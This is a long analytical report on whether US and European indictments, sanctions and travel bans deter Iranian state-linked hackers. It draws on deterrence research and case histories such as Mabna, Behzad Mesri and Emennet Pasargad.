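A US travel ban for hacking takes little away from most Iranian engineers, because the United States has barred nearly all Iranian citizens from entering since June 2025. European countries still offer some of them visas for study, work and conferences, so a European ban can block travel that an engineer might realistically have done. The ban also extends beyond the EU. Albania, Montenegro, Norway and several other non-members aligned themselves with the EU's March 2026 cyber listings, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine and several third countries join renewed EU sanctions against Russia*.

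The Gulf and Turkey may matter even more in ordinary life. Turkey normally admits Iranians without a visa, and Dubai has long been a place where they trade, bank and catch connecting flights. No Gulf government is known to have banned Iranian hackers from visiting, so the main risk there is arrest on a foreign warrant. (The war has made travel harder for all Iranians, which for now reduces the extra cost of being on someone's list.)

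Travel bans also make arrest warrants harder to carry out, because they keep hackers out of the countries most likely to detain them. This hardly matters for the commanders France has named, who already know that French prosecutors want them.

Turkey arrested Nima Golestaneh and Montenegro arrested Amir Barati, both Iranians accused of hacking, and both men ended up in the United States. There is no publicly known case of a country refusing to hand over an accused Iranian hacker. But two European governments have released Iranian engineers whom the United States wanted on other charges. France arrested Jalal Rohollahnejad, who was accused of trying to export technology to Iran illegally, and a French court approved his extradition. But in March 2020 France sent him home, and Iran released the French academic Roland Marchal. In January 2025 Italy freed Mohammad Abedini, whom American prosecutors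 accused of supplying drone technology to the IRGC, four days after Iran released the Italian journalist Cecilia Sala. Tehran probably had little reason to bargain for Barati, who had left Iran and become a Turkish citizen.

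## Why should punishment from abroad deter a hacker in Tehran?

Criminologists have studied for decades whether the threat of punishment prevents crime. Most of their evidence concerns people the local police can arrest, such as burglars and drunk drivers, so deterrence theory is hard to apply to an Iranian hacker.

### What makes a threat work

Since the eighteenth century, theorists have distinguished between the certainty of punishment (how likely an offender is to face it), its severity, and its speed (how soon it follows the crime). *Deterrence*, Nagin's review of the evidence, concludes that people respond much more to the chance of being caught than to the length of the sentence. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US government's National Institute of Justice, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

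Getting caught still has to have unpleasant consequences, but small ones can be enough. In one experiment that Nagin describes, the imminent threat of even a short jail stay was a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines. Much harsher threats have done less. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened people with 25 years or more in prison for a third serious felony, reduced arrests among those with two strikes by about 20 percent. Another study found that young American men thought they were 5.2 percentage points more likely to go to jail for car theft once they were old enough for the adult courts, but it found no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes.

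Even when deterrence works, its effects are usually weak, according to *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a review for a US military project. Tyler stresses that people act on the risk they perceive, which may be very different from the real risk. He cites an estimate that a risk below about 30 percent has little or no effect on behaviour.

The US threat against Iran's state hackers falls far short of that. Of the roughly 40 people whom prosecutors have publicly charged and linked to the IRGC or its contractors, one has reached the United States. A 30 percent rate would have required 12. The punishment is also slow, since many charges came five years or more after the hacking began. US law does threaten severe sentences, but severity matters least for deterrence.

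### A worked example

Durlauf and Nagin compare certainty with severity using the expected sentence, which is the chance of arrest multiplied by the length of the sentence. A 1 in 4 chance of one year in prison and a 1 in 40 chance of ten years both give an expected sentence of three months, but the research suggests that the first would deter more people.

The table illustrates a hypothetical case in which a contractor offers a job to a programmer in Tehran. Only two of its numbers come from real counts. One is the 1 in 40 above. The other comes from *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020), which found that US authorities had arrested 6 percent of the people charged in state-linked cases from five countries.

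| Situation | Chance of prison | Assumed sentence | Expected time in prison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US prosecutors charge him, and his odds are those of other alleged Iranian state hackers | 1 in 40 | 10 years | 3 months |
| US prosecutors charge him, and his odds are those in Hinck and Maurer's count | 6 in 100 | 10 years | 7 months |
| He takes the job, with a 1 in 4 chance that prosecutors ever charge him | 1 in 160 | 10 years | 3 weeks |
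| He refuses the job, and the security services imprison 1 in 10 people who refuse | 1 in 10 | 3 years | Nearly 4 months |

Ten years is probably too high. Karim Baratov, a Canadian who hacked for Russian intelligence officers, got five years, and Su Bin, who helped Chinese military hackers, got less than four.

Suppose the contractor pays 50% more than an ordinary employer and the programmer would stay for four years. He would earn an extra two years' ordinary pay. If his expected time in prison is three months, he should refuse the job only if he thinks a year in an American prison is worse than losing eight years' pay. Some people would think so. If his expected time is three weeks, the threshold rises to 32 years' pay.

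The last row may matter most, because if refusing were that dangerous, the contractor's job would be the safer choice even without the extra money. Nobody outside Iran knows how often the security services punish programmers who refuse, but Amir Barati's reported history of arrest and forced work suggests that some have little choice.

An average also obscures the difference between hackers who travel and those who stay in Iran, where US officers can't reach them. A burglar can be sure of avoiding arrest only by giving up burglary, but a hacker in Tehran can give up travelling abroad instead, so the threat of arrest may deter travel without deterring any hacking.

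Publicity can make the risk seem larger than it is, but perhaps not for long. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced offences until drivers realised that they were still unlikely to get caught. Iranian hackers can also count arrests, and may reach the same conclusion. Sealed charges may help, because a hacker can't conclude that he is safe just because he sees no wanted poster. Keitner suggests in *Attribution by Indictment* that not knowing how much the US government has found out, or which countries would hand them over, might deter attackers.

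### Costs that don't depend on prison

Much of the case for charging hackers in Iran rests on harms other than the official penalty. Nagin points out that losing the respect of friends and family, or one's social and economic standing, can hurt more than the penalty itself. An arrest can cause these losses before any trial, and perhaps a wanted poster can too. A named hacker also risks arrest in more than 100 countries that have extradition treaties with the United States, and foreign employers can find the charges with a search engine.

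These consequences could make recruitment harder. Hinck and Maurer suggest that exposure might discourage other hackers from signing up, and that security services might stop employing people whose names are public. They think exposure is more likely to work on contractors than on officials, because contractors have more choice about whom they work for.

A programmer who hopes to work in Germany loses that chance when prosecutors name him in an indictment, and quitting doesn't bring it back, because the warrant remains. The threat of charges gave him a reason to refuse the work, but once he is charged he has less to lose by continuing and fewer other places to find a job. Charges should therefore deter people who haven't yet taken up the work more than the people they name.

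The threat of punishment may also influence a hacker less than the rewards Iran can offer. In workplaces that use both rewards and penalties, rewards usually influence people more, according to Tyler's review. Iran can offer a hacker a salary and, as prosecutors alleged in the bank case, credit towards his military service. The United States offers money to people who inform on hackers but almost nothing to a hacker who stops.

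Hinck and Maurer sort the purposes of charges by how soon they can be achieved. The most immediate are attributing the attack and showing victims that the government has responded. They report that the 2016 charges over the attacks on American banks were largely a response to the banks' demands for public action. Over the following months or years, charges can help officials disrupt hacking by giving the Treasury a factual basis for sanctions and describing tools and methods that other potential victims can look for. In the long run, charges help establish international norms about what states may do.

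An indictment can serve these purposes better than a press statement because prosecutors expect to have to prove it in court. When the FBI blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures in 2014, many people doubted it. Keitner thinks the detailed charges of 2018 settled the matter. She divides the functions of such charges into coercion, deterrence and expression, which means defining acceptable behaviour and shaming violators. Since the governments concerned are hard to shame, she argues that the most important audience may be US allies and the public.

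People can learn a rule from criminal charges only if the charges make the rule clear. The charges against Chinese hackers focused on the theft of trade secrets, which China agreed in 2015 not to steal for commercial advantage. Hinck and Maurer found no such pattern in the Iranian cases, which ranged from flooding bank websites with traffic to extorting HBO. An official in Tehran who read all the Iranian charges might still not know which kinds of hacking the United States objects to most.

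### Whom to charge

Machtiger (2022), in *Deconstructing the U.S. Policy of Indicting Malicious State Cyber Actors*, tries to draw a clearer line. He proposes that investigators ask three questions once they are reasonably confident about who did the hacking, why, and to whom:

1. Does the hacker work for a foreign state? If not, charge him.
2. If he does, was the operation a legitimate state activity, such as ordinary spying? If so, don't charge him.
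3. If it wasn't legitimate, did it harm Americans or organisations outside government? If so, charge him. If not, leave it to diplomats and intelligence agencies.

Under this test, prosecutors would still charge the employees of Mersad and the Mabna Institute, because neither is a government body. They could also charge IRGC officers for hacking a presidential campaign, since Machtiger considers election interference illegitimate and a campaign isn't part of the government. They would charge a contractor who spied on the US Treasury, but not an IRGC officer who did the same.

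The first question is hard to answer in Iran, where a hacker may work for a contractor and an IRGC unit at the same time. Machtiger suggests that always charging contractors might push governments to use their own staff, which would make the hacking easier for US intelligence to track. But this could also weaken deterrence, because contractors can turn the work down, while government staff take orders.

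### The objections

James Lewis of the Washington think tank CSIS wrote in 2016 that "Iran's leaders do not burst into tears when they are named", meaning that naming works only if consequences follow or seem likely to. Others think that charges without arrests make the United States look weak. Machtiger quotes critics who called the charges against Chinese hackers "a magnificent failure" and "speaking loudly and carrying a small stick". The Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith made a similar argument about Iran. He thought the United States might embolden other hackers by freeing Nima Golestaneh and then, two months later, charging seven men it could not arrest.

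Lewis supported the Iranian indictments. He regarded them as a consequence in themselves because they showed hackers that they were no longer invisible, but he warned that the effect would wear off unless the government kept renewing it. Defenders also argue that doing nothing would look even weaker. But Hinck and Maurer say that once charges are routine, any hack that doesn't lead to them may seem to have American permission. In *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?*, Maurer and Hinck (2019) add that foreign governments come to expect and plan for charges, so each new set puts less pressure on them.

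Being named might even be an honour. An IRGC officer's colleagues may admire him for angering the FBI, which would turn the social cost that Nagin describes into a benefit. This is plausible for committed supporters of the regime, and Tyler notes that threats work poorly against people who act from conviction. But admiration doesn't help him get a visa, and it depends on what the Americans publish. For example, the Treasury's claim that some MOIS hackers put their own profits first is unlikely to impress their employers.

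Charges can also reveal how investigators work. Dave Aitel (2016), in *The Folly of “Naming and Shaming” Iran*, argued that with the bank indictment the United States had probably sacrificed intelligence sources to send little more than a vague message. Machtiger describes how a journalist worked out that the FBI had probably found its photographs of Russian military hackers through a Russian face-recognition website. The Russians could then make such searches harder by removing their officers' pictures from the internet.

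Officials review indictments to protect secrets, and revealing some evidence makes an accusation more convincing. Prosecutors can also wait until a source is no longer useful. By then, as Maurer and Hinck point out, the hackers may have changed their methods or stopped working for the government. Protecting sources may explain part of the long delay before many charges.

Another concern is retaliation. Aitel feared that other governments would follow the precedent by charging American hackers, and a Computerworld columnist asked whether Iran might indict National Security Agency staff over Stuxnet, the malware that damaged the country's nuclear programme. Aitel also warned that charging Iranians could make Americans in Iranian prisons more valuable for exchanges and prolong their detention.

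By 2020, according to Hinck and Maurer, US adversaries had not charged any American officials. The clearest cases of retaliation followed arrests. Russia sanctioned US Justice Department officials after the hacker Roman Seleznev was extradited, and China detained the Canadian Michael Kovrig after Canada arrested a Huawei executive. Iran's prisoner exchanges with France and Italy also involved engineers already in custody. Charges without arrests therefore put foreigners in Iran at fairly little risk, but they are also a weak deterrent. Arresting more hackers would make the threat more credible but also give Tehran more reason to take hostages.

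Finally, the people prosecutors charge are often not the people who gave the orders. Hinck and Maurer found that no indictment in their set named a high-ranking official, perhaps because it is hard to prove what senior people knew or because Washington wanted to limit the diplomatic damage. The American and French measures against IRGC-CEC commanders partly answer this objection. Junior hackers who had a choice are still responsible for what they did, but punishing a conscript or someone the MOIS forced to work is harder to justify, and it can't deter others who also have no choice.

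### The hacker's decision and the state's

In 2024 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told the Iranian government in a Justice Department announcement that "you and your hackers can't hide behind your keyboards". He was addressing both the government and its hackers, who have very different things to lose. A hacker may care about pay, travel and prison, while the government cares about intelligence, revenge and its own survival. The government can't be imprisoned, and it can hire another hacker when it loses one.

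Tyler describes the same problem with drug dealers. Locking one up has little effect on the crime rate because someone else takes over the business. A skilled hacker is probably harder to replace, and the teams are small, so losing a few good people could delay an operation. But if programmers become reluctant, the state can pay them more, use conscripts or threaten them. Each option has drawbacks for the state, which count as disruption, but Iran can keep hacking as long as it thinks the results are worth it.

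Tehran values those results highly because they serve as revenge. Goldsmith writes in *Is the U.S. a Hypocrite on Iran Cyberattack?* that intelligence experts have long speculated that the attacks on American banks were retaliation for an American-led cyberattack on Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Court Watch, a news site, described the 2026 attack on the medical company Stryker as retaliation for a deadly US strike on an Iranian elementary school. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast in March 2026 pointed to Iran's willingness to retaliate long after the event that angered it. A government that wants revenge for bombing is unlikely to give it up so that its hackers can travel abroad.

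Deterring the state wouldn't necessarily stop the hackers either. If the Iranian government ordered its contractors to leave American universities alone, a company that also sold stolen papers to private customers would still have a reason to continue, and the government controls such companies only loosely.

Governments sometimes change course when they have something valuable to protect. Lewis credited the 2014 charges against Chinese officers with helping to produce the 2015 agreement on commercial spying, but China also faced the threat of sanctions and had a lot of trade to lose. By late 2018 the United States was accusing it of breaking the agreement. Iran has much less business with the United States to protect. Just Security's *Deterrence by Indictment?*, published on the day of the 2016 bank charges, noted that cyber sanctions might be more effective if the nuclear deal loosened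 the other sanctions on Iran. Those sanctions have since tightened instead, and the war has left Iran with even less to lose from an indictment.

Foreign companies that deal with the IRGC often have more to lose than the IRGC itself. When prosecutors announced the first Mabna charges in 2018, Rhea Siers, a former National Security Agency official, told The Cipher Brief that fear of American indictments would not stop the IRGC from hacking. But she thought banks and other businesses might stop working with the IRGC, because charges reveal which apparently private companies are connected to it.

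## Did the people and companies that were named stop?

At least one man did not stop, according to the US Treasury. Prosecutors first charged Behzad Mesri in 2017, and the Treasury says that by 2023 he was helping to run a group that hacked for the MOIS. Several organisations that governments had exposed also carried on, some under new names. US prosecutors have publicly charged 52 people, but there is no public evidence about what most of them did next.

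### The Mabna charges of March 2018

Gholamreza Rafatnejad and Ehsan Mohammadi allegedly founded the Mabna Institute in about 2013 to help Iranian universities steal access to foreign research. On 23 March 2018, prosecutors in New York published charges against both men and seven associates, accusing them of breaking into 320 universities, 144 of them American.

According to the Justice Department's *Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*, the hackers looked up a professor's interests and publications, then wrote to the professor posing as an academic at another university. The email praised a recent article and asked about several others, with links. The links led to a copy of the professor's university login page, at a web address that looked almost right. Professors who thought they had been logged out typed in their passwords, which the hackers recorded. The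 hackers targeted more than 100,000 accounts and got into about 8,000.

They used a cruder technique against companies and government bodies, password spraying, in which they tried a few common passwords on a long list of employees. Once inside an account, they copied the whole mailbox and often set a rule that forwarded future emails to them. The two websites that served customers in Iran were Megapaper, which sold the stolen papers, and Gigapaper, which sold access to university libraries through professors' hijacked accounts.

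The Treasury sanctioned all nine men and the company the same day. In *Deputy Attorney General Rosenstein Delivers Remarks Announcing Nine Iranians Charged*, Rod Rosenstein predicted that the case would disrupt Mabna's operations and deter similar crimes by others. He argued that the men had lost their anonymity, that more than 100 countries were unsafe for them to visit, and that they would struggle to do business outside Iran. The government was also giving companies technical information to help them block Mabna's hacking, and the FBI had already told foreign police about victims in their countries.

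### The phishing continued

Researchers could check the prediction about disruption almost at once. On 5 April 2018, 13 days after the Mabna charges, the security company PhishLabs reported that the group's attacks on universities were continuing "unabated". That August, *Back to School*, a report by the security company Secureworks, described 16 web domains holding more than 300 fake sites and login pages for 76 universities in 14 countries. Secureworks thought the Mabna group was probably responsible.

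Cobalt Dickens sent another large wave of phishing emails in July and August 2019, aimed at more than 60 universities, according to CyberScoop's *‘Cobalt Dickens’ group is phishing universities at scale again, researchers say* (2019). The article quoted Secureworks as saying that the hackers "have not changed their operations despite law enforcement activity". Recorded Future found suspected Mabna hackers still stealing passwords on a large scale in 2020, with much the same methods.

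The charges and sanctions did little, perhaps partly because the operation was so cheap. Secureworks' *COBALT DICKENS Goes Back to School…Again* reports that the hackers used free domains, free security certificates and publicly available tools. Sanctions make it harder to pay foreign suppliers, which matters little to someone who isn't paying any. If a university blocked a fake login page, the hackers could replace it at little cost.

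None of this shows that the nine men were still at work, because the security companies recognised the group by its methods and web addresses and could not see who was sending the emails. Mabna also had people whom prosecutors had not named. Amir Barati, whose name did not become public until 2026, allegedly drew up target lists, wrote phishing messages and tracked the campaigns' progress. The phishing could therefore have continued even if all nine had quit as soon as they were named.

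Rosenstein's prediction about travel may have held up better. There is no public record of any of the nine being caught abroad in the eight years since. By contrast, police found Barati, who had seen no wanted poster of himself, on holiday in Montenegro.

### What the 2026 indictment adds

On 18 August 2026 prosecutors charged the nine men again, along with eight others. The details only partly support the conclusion that the first charges failed.

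In Iran Watch's copy of the announcement, prosecutors still say the campaign against universities ran "through at least December 2017", as they did in 2018. The list of victims has grown only slightly, from 36 American companies to 42 and from 176 foreign universities to 178. As an example of Mabna's "continued efforts" to target institutions, prosecutors give the 2017 break-in at the television company HBO, which happened before they had publicly charged anyone at Mabna.

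Four of the 14 counts might cover more recent hacking. Counts 11 to 14 accuse Keyvan Fayyaz, Saber Shahbazi and Mojtaba Galekuhi of breaking into companies and at least two government bodies, partly by password spraying. Prosecutors gave no dates for these break-ins in their announcement. (The usual five-year limit on bringing charges doesn't settle the matter either. The same indictment evidently includes counts over the 2017 HBO hack, so prosecutors must have filed some charges earlier in secret or relied on an exception to the limit.)

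Six days later, the Treasury said that Fayyaz, Shahbazi and a third man, Mohammad Reza Kadkhoda'i, had been stealing data from American energy companies, defence contractors, hospitals, technology firms and financial institutions since at least late 2023. In the summer of 2024 they allegedly broke into local, state and federal government offices. This sounds like the hacking in counts 11 to 14, but the names don't quite match, because prosecutors charged Galekuhi, not Kadkhoda'i. Neither department has publicly said that the cases are the same.

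The United States had not publicly named any of these men before 2026, so their hacking isn't evidence that naming a person fails to stop that person. The Treasury Department did not mention the original nine in its account of the group, so there is no official public claim that any of them kept hacking after March 2018.

Officials also promised less the second time. John Eisenberg, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, said prosecutors would pursue the accused "for as long as it takes", and the FBI's James Barnacle spoke of continuing to disrupt them. Jamie McDonald, the US attorney in Manhattan, used the word "deter" only about the government, saying that neither sophistication nor distance "will deter us", according to ABC News' *17 Iranians charged in US cyber theft campaign, federal prosecutors say* (2026).

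### Behzad Mesri

Mesri, who also used the name Skote Vahshat, is the only one of the 17 whom the government had named repeatedly before 2026. In the HBO case, prosecutors allege that he stole scripts and unaired episodes and demanded a ransom for them.

| Date | Measure against Mesri | What he had allegedly done | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2017 | Indictment | Hacked HBO and tried to extort it | 2017 |
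| 23 March 2018 | Sanctions | The same | 2017 |
| 13 February 2019 | Indictment, alongside Monica Witt | Helped to hack her former colleagues in US intelligence | 2014–2015 |
| 13 February 2019 | Further sanctions | Worked for the contractor Net Peygard Samavat | Before February 2019 |
| 18 August 2026 | Indictment and reward offer | Took part in Mabna's hacking | University campaign from about 2013 to at least December 2017 |
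| 24 August 2026 | Public accusation by the Treasury | Led a group that hacked for the MOIS | Since at least summer 2023 |

The case that Mesri continued rests on the last row, where the Treasury said that he and Galekuhi had led the group since at least the summer of 2023. His three indictments don't show that he kept going back to hacking, because the second covers older acts than the first, and his counts in the third appear to concern the university campaign and related hacking. He is not charged in counts 11 to 14.

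The Treasury could make that accusation without meeting prosecutors' standard of proof, and it has not published its evidence. But it named the other members, dated some of the break-ins and described what each man did, so the claim is more specific than a general statement that he remained a threat. If it is true, Mesri kept working in hacking despite two indictments and two rounds of sanctions. They might have changed his job, since the Treasury says that three other members carried out most of the break-ins, but he could equally have become a manager because he was experienced.

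His colleagues provide a second test. Prosecutors now say that five other men helped Mesri hack HBO: Fayyaz, Shahbazi, Arman Kahzadian, Saeid Houshyar and Manouchehr Hashemloo. They would have noticed the FBI's wanted poster for Mesri. Three of the five were hacking or stealing cryptocurrency again by 2023, according to the Treasury. It did not mention Houshyar or Hashemloo, who may have quit, moved to another employer or escaped its notice.

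The HBO case may not have frightened those five much. Prosecutors named one of the six alleged hackers within months but took almost nine years to name the rest, and even the man they named first stayed free. A hacker who expects to go unnamed for years has less reason to worry about an indictment, and a successful extortion would have been worth millions.

The Treasury accuses Galekuhi and Shahbazi of the 2025 theft from an Iranian telecommunications company, and Iranian police could arrest them for that without an extradition treaty. They may have thought that their work for the MOIS would protect them, or that nobody would find out. Either way, a New York court is unlikely to deter people who were willing to risk arrest in Iran.

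### Emennet Pasargad keeps changing its name

Net Peygard Samavat, the contractor for which Mesri allegedly worked, has kept operating for even longer. After the United States sanctioned it in February 2019, it became Eeleyanet Gostar and then Emennet Pasargad. By 2024 it was using the name Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan, and the State Department now calls the group Shahid Shushtari. CyberMaterial's *US Offers 10 Million Bounty For Hackers* lists most of these names. The table lists the measures against the company and what it allegedly did between them.

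| Date | Measure | Alleged operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 | US sanctions | |
| August–November 2020 | | Interference in the US presidential election |
| November 2021 | Charges against two employees; new US sanctions on the company and its leaders | |
| February 2022 | US reward offer | |
| January 2023 | | Sale of Charlie Hebdo's stolen subscriber database |
| Summer 2023 | | Hijacking of a Swedish text-message service |
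| Summer 2024 | | Break-in at a company that ran advertising screens during the Paris Olympics |
| October 2024 | US and Israeli advisory on its methods | |
| December 2025 | New US reward offer | |
| March 2026 | EU sanctions | |

The 2020 operation matters most for deterrence because it began 18 months after the first sanctions. Prosecutors later charged two employees, Seyyed Mohammad Hosein Musa Kazemi and Sajjad Kashian. According to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Seyed Mohammad Hosein Mousa Kazemi* (2021), the two men took part in a campaign that lasted from at least August to November 2020. The hackers downloaded information on more than 100,000 voters from a state election website. They then emailed tens of thousands of registered voters, posing as the Proud Boys, an American far-right group, and threatened them with violence if they did not vote for Donald Trump.

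Prosecutors allege that the day after the election, the hackers tried to get back into the network of an American media company they had broken into earlier, which might have let them publish false stories. The attempt failed because the FBI had already warned the company, which had locked them out. This was a year before anyone filed charges.

The company's next known operations mostly targeted people outside the United States. But Microsoft reported in October 2024 that the same group had been probing election-related websites in several American swing states, which weakens the argument that the 2021 charges had made it more careful about attacking the United States. It may also have had other reasons for turning to Europe and Israel, such as the Quran burnings in Sweden, Charlie Hebdo's cartoons of Iran's supreme leader and the war in Gaza.

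When the company changes its name, it has to register again, open accounts and explain itself to suppliers. Western agencies also have to connect the new name with the old one. This disruption evidently wasn't enough to prevent the next operation. The sanctions may even have made the company behave more like a covert unit, which would make it harder to follow.

No one has publicly accused Kazemi or Kashian of hacking anyone after November 2021, and the company could have carried on without them. Its manager, Mohammad Bagher Shirinkar, clearly stayed. The Treasury sanctioned him in 2021. SecurityWeek's *US Posts $10 Million Bounty for Iranian Hackers* reports that the State Department still considered him the group's leader four years later, when it offered a reward for information on him. Shirinkar is the strongest example after Mesri of a named person who continued, although the US government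 accuses him of running operations rather than of hacking anyone himself.

### The commanders behind the CyberAv3ngers

Shirinkar was also one of the six IRGC-CEC officials whom the Treasury sanctioned on 2 February 2024 over the Unitronics attacks. The criminal cases were often slow and named junior programmers, but these sanctions named senior people and came less than three months after the hackers, calling themselves the CyberAv3ngers, had put their messages on the screens of American water controllers. If naming senior people quickly is enough to deter attacks, this case should show it.

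The evidence since then is discouraging. France says the unit behind the CyberAv3ngers sabotaged refrigeration at about 700 food retail sites in October 2026, which did far more harm than the Unitronics attacks. It names Mahdi Lashgarian, another of the six, as one of the unit's commanders. It also still regards a third, Hamid Reza Lashgarian, as head of the whole IRGC-CEC, though the State Department disagrees.

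Allied governments publicly described three of the six as being in charge of state hackers long after the listing. They named Shirinkar in December 2025, 22 months after it, and the two Lashgarians in November 2026, 33 months after it. There seems to be no comparable accusation against the other three, Hamid Homayunfal, Milad Mansuri and Reza Mohammad Amin Saberian. Those three may still be in their posts, since governments usually name an officer only when they have a reason to.

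It isn't surprising that IRGC commanders stayed on. A military officer can't easily resign over American sanctions, especially after the United States has started bombing his country, and he would lose his career if he did. The French case does rule out the idea that the listing made the unit abandon industrial sabotage. (American officials also suspect Iran of the attacks on water systems in Minnesota in the summer of 2026, but have not publicly tied them to these six men.)

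### The Trump campaign's emails

On 27 September 2024, less than six weeks before the presidential election, prosecutors charged three alleged IRGC employees, Masoud Jalili, Seyyed Ali Aghamiri and Yaser Balaghi, with hacking Donald Trump's campaign. The hackers allegedly stole campaign documents and offered them to people connected with Joe Biden's campaign, who did not reply, and then to journalists. The Justice Department's *Three IRGC Cyber Actors Indicted for ‘Hack-and-Leak’ Operation* describes the hack as the latest phase of a wider conspiracy against current and former US officials.

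Someone using the persona "Robert" continued to hand out the stolen emails after the charges, and Reuters reported in late October that an American political group had published some of them. But editors and voters could learn from the indictment where the emails came from, which may have reduced their value. Journalists could also consider the source when deciding how to treat them.

In May 2025 Robert told Reuters that the operation was over and he was "retired". A few weeks later Israel and the United States attacked Iran. By early July he was back in touch, saying he had about 100 gigabytes of emails from people around Trump, including the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and might sell them. American officials dismissed the threat as propaganda.

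This doesn't show that Jalili, Aghamiri or Balaghi had resumed hacking. Robert could threaten to publish emails stolen in 2024 without breaking into anything new, and he may have been someone else in the same organisation. But his short retirement is a good reason not to treat silence as proof that hackers have stopped. An observer in June 2025 could have pointed to eight months without a major leak and the leaker's own statement that he had finished. The bombing seems to have changed his mind, or his superiors' minds, within weeks.

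### Handala and the FBI

In March 2026, the US government seized four web addresses under a court order, two belonging to Handala and one each to its fellow MOIS personas Homeland Justice and Karma. By the time The Record reported the seizures, a group claiming to be Handala had already opened a new site. FBI Director Kash Patel said the agency was "not done" with Iranian hacking.

Handala then published emails from Patel's personal account. By 27 March the FBI had confirmed the break-in. Breached.Company, a security news site, put the published material at 836 megabytes. The leak embarrassed the FBI, which had just announced a success, and its timing made it look like a reply to the seizures. But hackers often hold stolen emails until publishing them is useful, so Handala may have entered the account before the seizures. In that case, the seizures would have affected the date of the leak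 but not the decision to hack Patel.

Seizing a web address is unlikely to deter a group that wants attention. The FBI's announcement brought Handala a lot of publicity, and the group can build a replacement site quickly. The seizures could still be worthwhile if they broke links that enemies were using to find dissidents' home addresses, or gave investigators information about who ran the sites, but outsiders wouldn't be able to see either result.

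Handala also differs from Mesri and Shirinkar because the March measures targeted a persona rather than an individual. Anyone at the MOIS can keep using the name, so its survival does not show whether particular employees left. In August, five months after the seizures, American officials expected Iranian cyber operations to continue whether or not the fighting eased, according to Defense One's *DOJ charges 17 Iranians in cybertheft campaign* (2026).

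### Who went quiet?

Of the hackers named, the two men behind the SamSam ransomware, Faramarz Shahi Savandi and Mohammad Mehdi Shah Mansouri, are the most likely to have stopped. No well-known SamSam attack has occurred since prosecutors charged them in November 2018.

A lack of reported attacks is more informative here than in a spying case, because ransomware victims know at once that they have been attacked, and many have to tell their customers. The pressure was unusually broad. On the day of the charges, the Treasury sanctioned two other Iranians who had allegedly turned the ransoms into rials, and for the first time it published a sanctioned person's Bitcoin addresses. If the two men did give up, losing a way to cash out may have mattered more than the wanted posters. They also allegedly worked for themselves, so nobody could order them to continue. But they could have written new ransomware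 under another name, or retired on the $6 million they had already collected.

None of the seven men charged in 2016 over the attacks on American banks appears in a later US indictment. Their campaign had ended long before the charges, so the charges could at most have persuaded them not to start another. That would be hard to establish without knowing what jobs the men took afterwards. Their companies, ITSecTeam and Mersad, could have closed, changed their names or found ordinary customers.

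Prosecutors have hardly ever accused a named Iranian hacker of continuing to hack. Judging by their announcements, they have not clearly charged any of the 52 defendants with hacking he did after they first published his name. Only one defendant, Mesri, appears in more than one case.

The lack of a second indictment is weak evidence that a hacker has stopped. The first warrant still stands, so a new indictment adds little to what officers can do if they catch him. Preparing one takes months and may reveal how the FBI is watching him. Charges also usually come so late that anyone who was named in 2024 and kept going would probably not appear in a new indictment yet.

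Leaving out the recent cases gives a fairer count. US prosecutors had publicly charged 32 people by the end of 2020, nearly all of them Iranians in Iran. Mesri seems to be the only one whom a US department has accused by name of hacking after he was charged. One in 32 is a minimum for the number who continued, and public records are not enough to work out a maximum.

Mesri's case shows how misleading a lack of new accusations can be. The US government published no widely known new accusation against him between February 2019 and August 2026. If the Treasury is right, he spent at least the last three of those years leading a group that broke into American companies and government offices. Before August 2026, anyone listing hackers who had been named and then disappeared would have included him, perhaps as a success, since he had already faced two indictments and two rounds of sanctions.

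Groups can also seem to disappear when researchers lose interest in them. Malpedia, a reference database of malware and hacking groups, lists the published reports on the group that phished universities for Mabna. The newest is from December 2020. The hackers may have stopped soon afterwards, or better login security at universities may have made the old fake pages less useful. Security companies may also have decided that new fake library pages were no longer worth writing about. The 2026 charges don't show which explanation is right, because prosecutors did not extend the dates of the university campaign.

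Shorter gaps in activity can have ordinary causes. Recorded Future (2021) found a clear lull in suspected Mabna activity in March and April 2020, around the Persian new year, when many Iranians take a long holiday. Universities in much of the world were also closing because of the pandemic. If prosecutors had published new charges in mid-March 2020, the lull would have looked like deterrence.

The public evidence is also biased in the other direction, toward hackers who continued. When a named hacker breaks into another company, the victim, a security firm or a government may eventually publish it, but nobody announces that he has taken a job building websites for a bank. A hacker who has quit also has good reasons to say nothing, because he would be admitting to crimes for which he can still be arrested, and his former employers might not like the attention. Most of the well-documented cases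 will therefore be people who kept hacking, whatever share of those named actually stopped.

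## What have studies of exposed hacking groups found?

Most named hackers drop out of the public record, but hacking groups are easier to follow because they keep attacking new victims, often with tools that researchers have seen before. Studies of these groups suggest that hackers often lose a few weeks of work when they are exposed. Two Chinese groups disappeared after the United States charged some of their members, but there is no equally clear case of an Iranian state group stopping.

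### Eight groups after exposure

In spring 2020 nine graduate students at Columbia University studied what hacking groups did after someone exposed them. The idea came from the bank Standard Chartered, which wanted to know how leaks about Iranian hackers had affected them. Columbia SIPA's *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020) covers eight groups. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a skilled group that keeps coming back.)

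For each group, the students drew up a timeline of known attacks and of disclosures, which included security companies' reports, leaks and indictments. They looked for pauses after each disclosure, then asked specialists in government and industry whether they had read the timeline correctly. They ignored disclosures that revealed only web addresses, server addresses or malware fingerprints, because hackers can replace those easily.

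| Group | Country | Main disclosures | Reported effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APT1 | China | Company report, 2013; US charges, 2014 | Stopped for a month after the report and needed five to recover; disappeared after the charges |
| APT10 | China | Company report, 2017; US charges, 2018 | Stopped for seven to ten weeks after the report; disappeared after the charges |
| APT28 | Russia | US charges, 2018 | Stopped for about three months |
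| APT29 | Russia | Company reports | Carried on, sometimes more actively |
| APT38 | North Korea | Company reports; US charges, 2018 | Carried on |
| Cobalt | None (criminal) | Company reports; arrest of its supposed leader, 2018 | Carried on |
| APT33 | Iran | Company reports | Carried on |
| APT34 | Iran | More than 25 reports and leaks | Stopped once, for eight to ten weeks |

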